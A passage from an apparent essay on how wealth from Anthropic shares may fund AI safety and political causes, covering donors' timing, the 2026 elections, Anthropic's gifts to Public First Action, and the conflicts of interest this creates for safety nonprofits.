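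Donors who spend slowly may still be consistent. They may agree with MacAskill that money will be most useful during the intelligence explosion, or they may plan to help people who will still be poor after AI arrives. But a donor with either plan should be able to say what they are waiting for, and the co-founders haven't announced such a plan.

Staffing is a more ordinary explanation. Reich finds that rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be highly effective, want to give everything away in their lifetimes and don't want to employ many people. He thinks they can usually have only two of the three. His solution is to give large sums to an organisation that already has grantmakers, such as Coefficient Giving. But Berger expects new donors to follow Coefficient Giving's advice well under half the time. Leaving the choice to one organisation would also make the field even more dependent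 on its judgment.

### Political money has a deadline

Political donors can't let their money grow while they decide, because it can do almost nothing for an election after the vote. A donor who missed the American elections on 3 November 2026 must wait two years for the next national ones. The chance that transformative AI arrives before then is 18% with a seven-year median timeline and 30% with the Metaculus hazard.

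Anthropic's listing came 15 days too late for the 2026 elections, and the lockup would have prevented most staff from selling their shares anyway. This money therefore can't influence national elections until 2028. The Public Benefit Fund won't take part, because Anthropic has ruled out using the equity it holds for lobbying or political gifts.

The company itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Leading the Future, a rival political network that opposes strict AI regulation, had started a year earlier with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman.

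Anthropic (2026) says its gifts may pay only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. The gifts can therefore affect what politicians promise and which laws they pass, and some of the work they fund can continue after election day. But July was late for a second gift if the aim was to shape the debate before November, because an organisation that receives $20 million 15 weeks before a vote has little time to hire staff or test its message.

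### When safety money comes from AI shares

The conflict of interest that AI shares create for a single funder can also affect the whole field. A law that cut Anthropic's share price by 30% would cost the three pools of money about $79 billion, nearly eighty times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Nonprofits that hope to receive some of the money might hesitate to support such a law even if no donor asked them not to.

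Giving shares away doesn't fully remove the donor's own conflict of interest. Sataua reports that each of Anthropic's co-founders can give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to use the special share that carries 50.1% of the votes. A co-founder could therefore fund a group that investigates AI companies while helping to run one of them. The Public Benefit Fund has a more direct conflict, because Anthropic owns it outright.

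These interests don't always lead AI companies to want weaker rules. Anthropic wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of AI models that could cause catastrophic harm, even though this could cost it a lot of money. But a company can sincerely support rules it can accept and still not fund campaigns to stop its work altogether. Berger told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and the same worry applies if AI companies' owners choose which of their critics can afford to operate.

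Nonprofits could reduce the problem by publishing how much of their income comes from people who hold AI shares or work at AI companies. Donors could sell their shares soon after the lockup ends and give the cash to grantmakers with no stake in the industry. For organisations that investigate AI companies, large unconditional grants paid in advance would be safer than yearly renewals, because the donor could not cut off the money after an unwelcome report.
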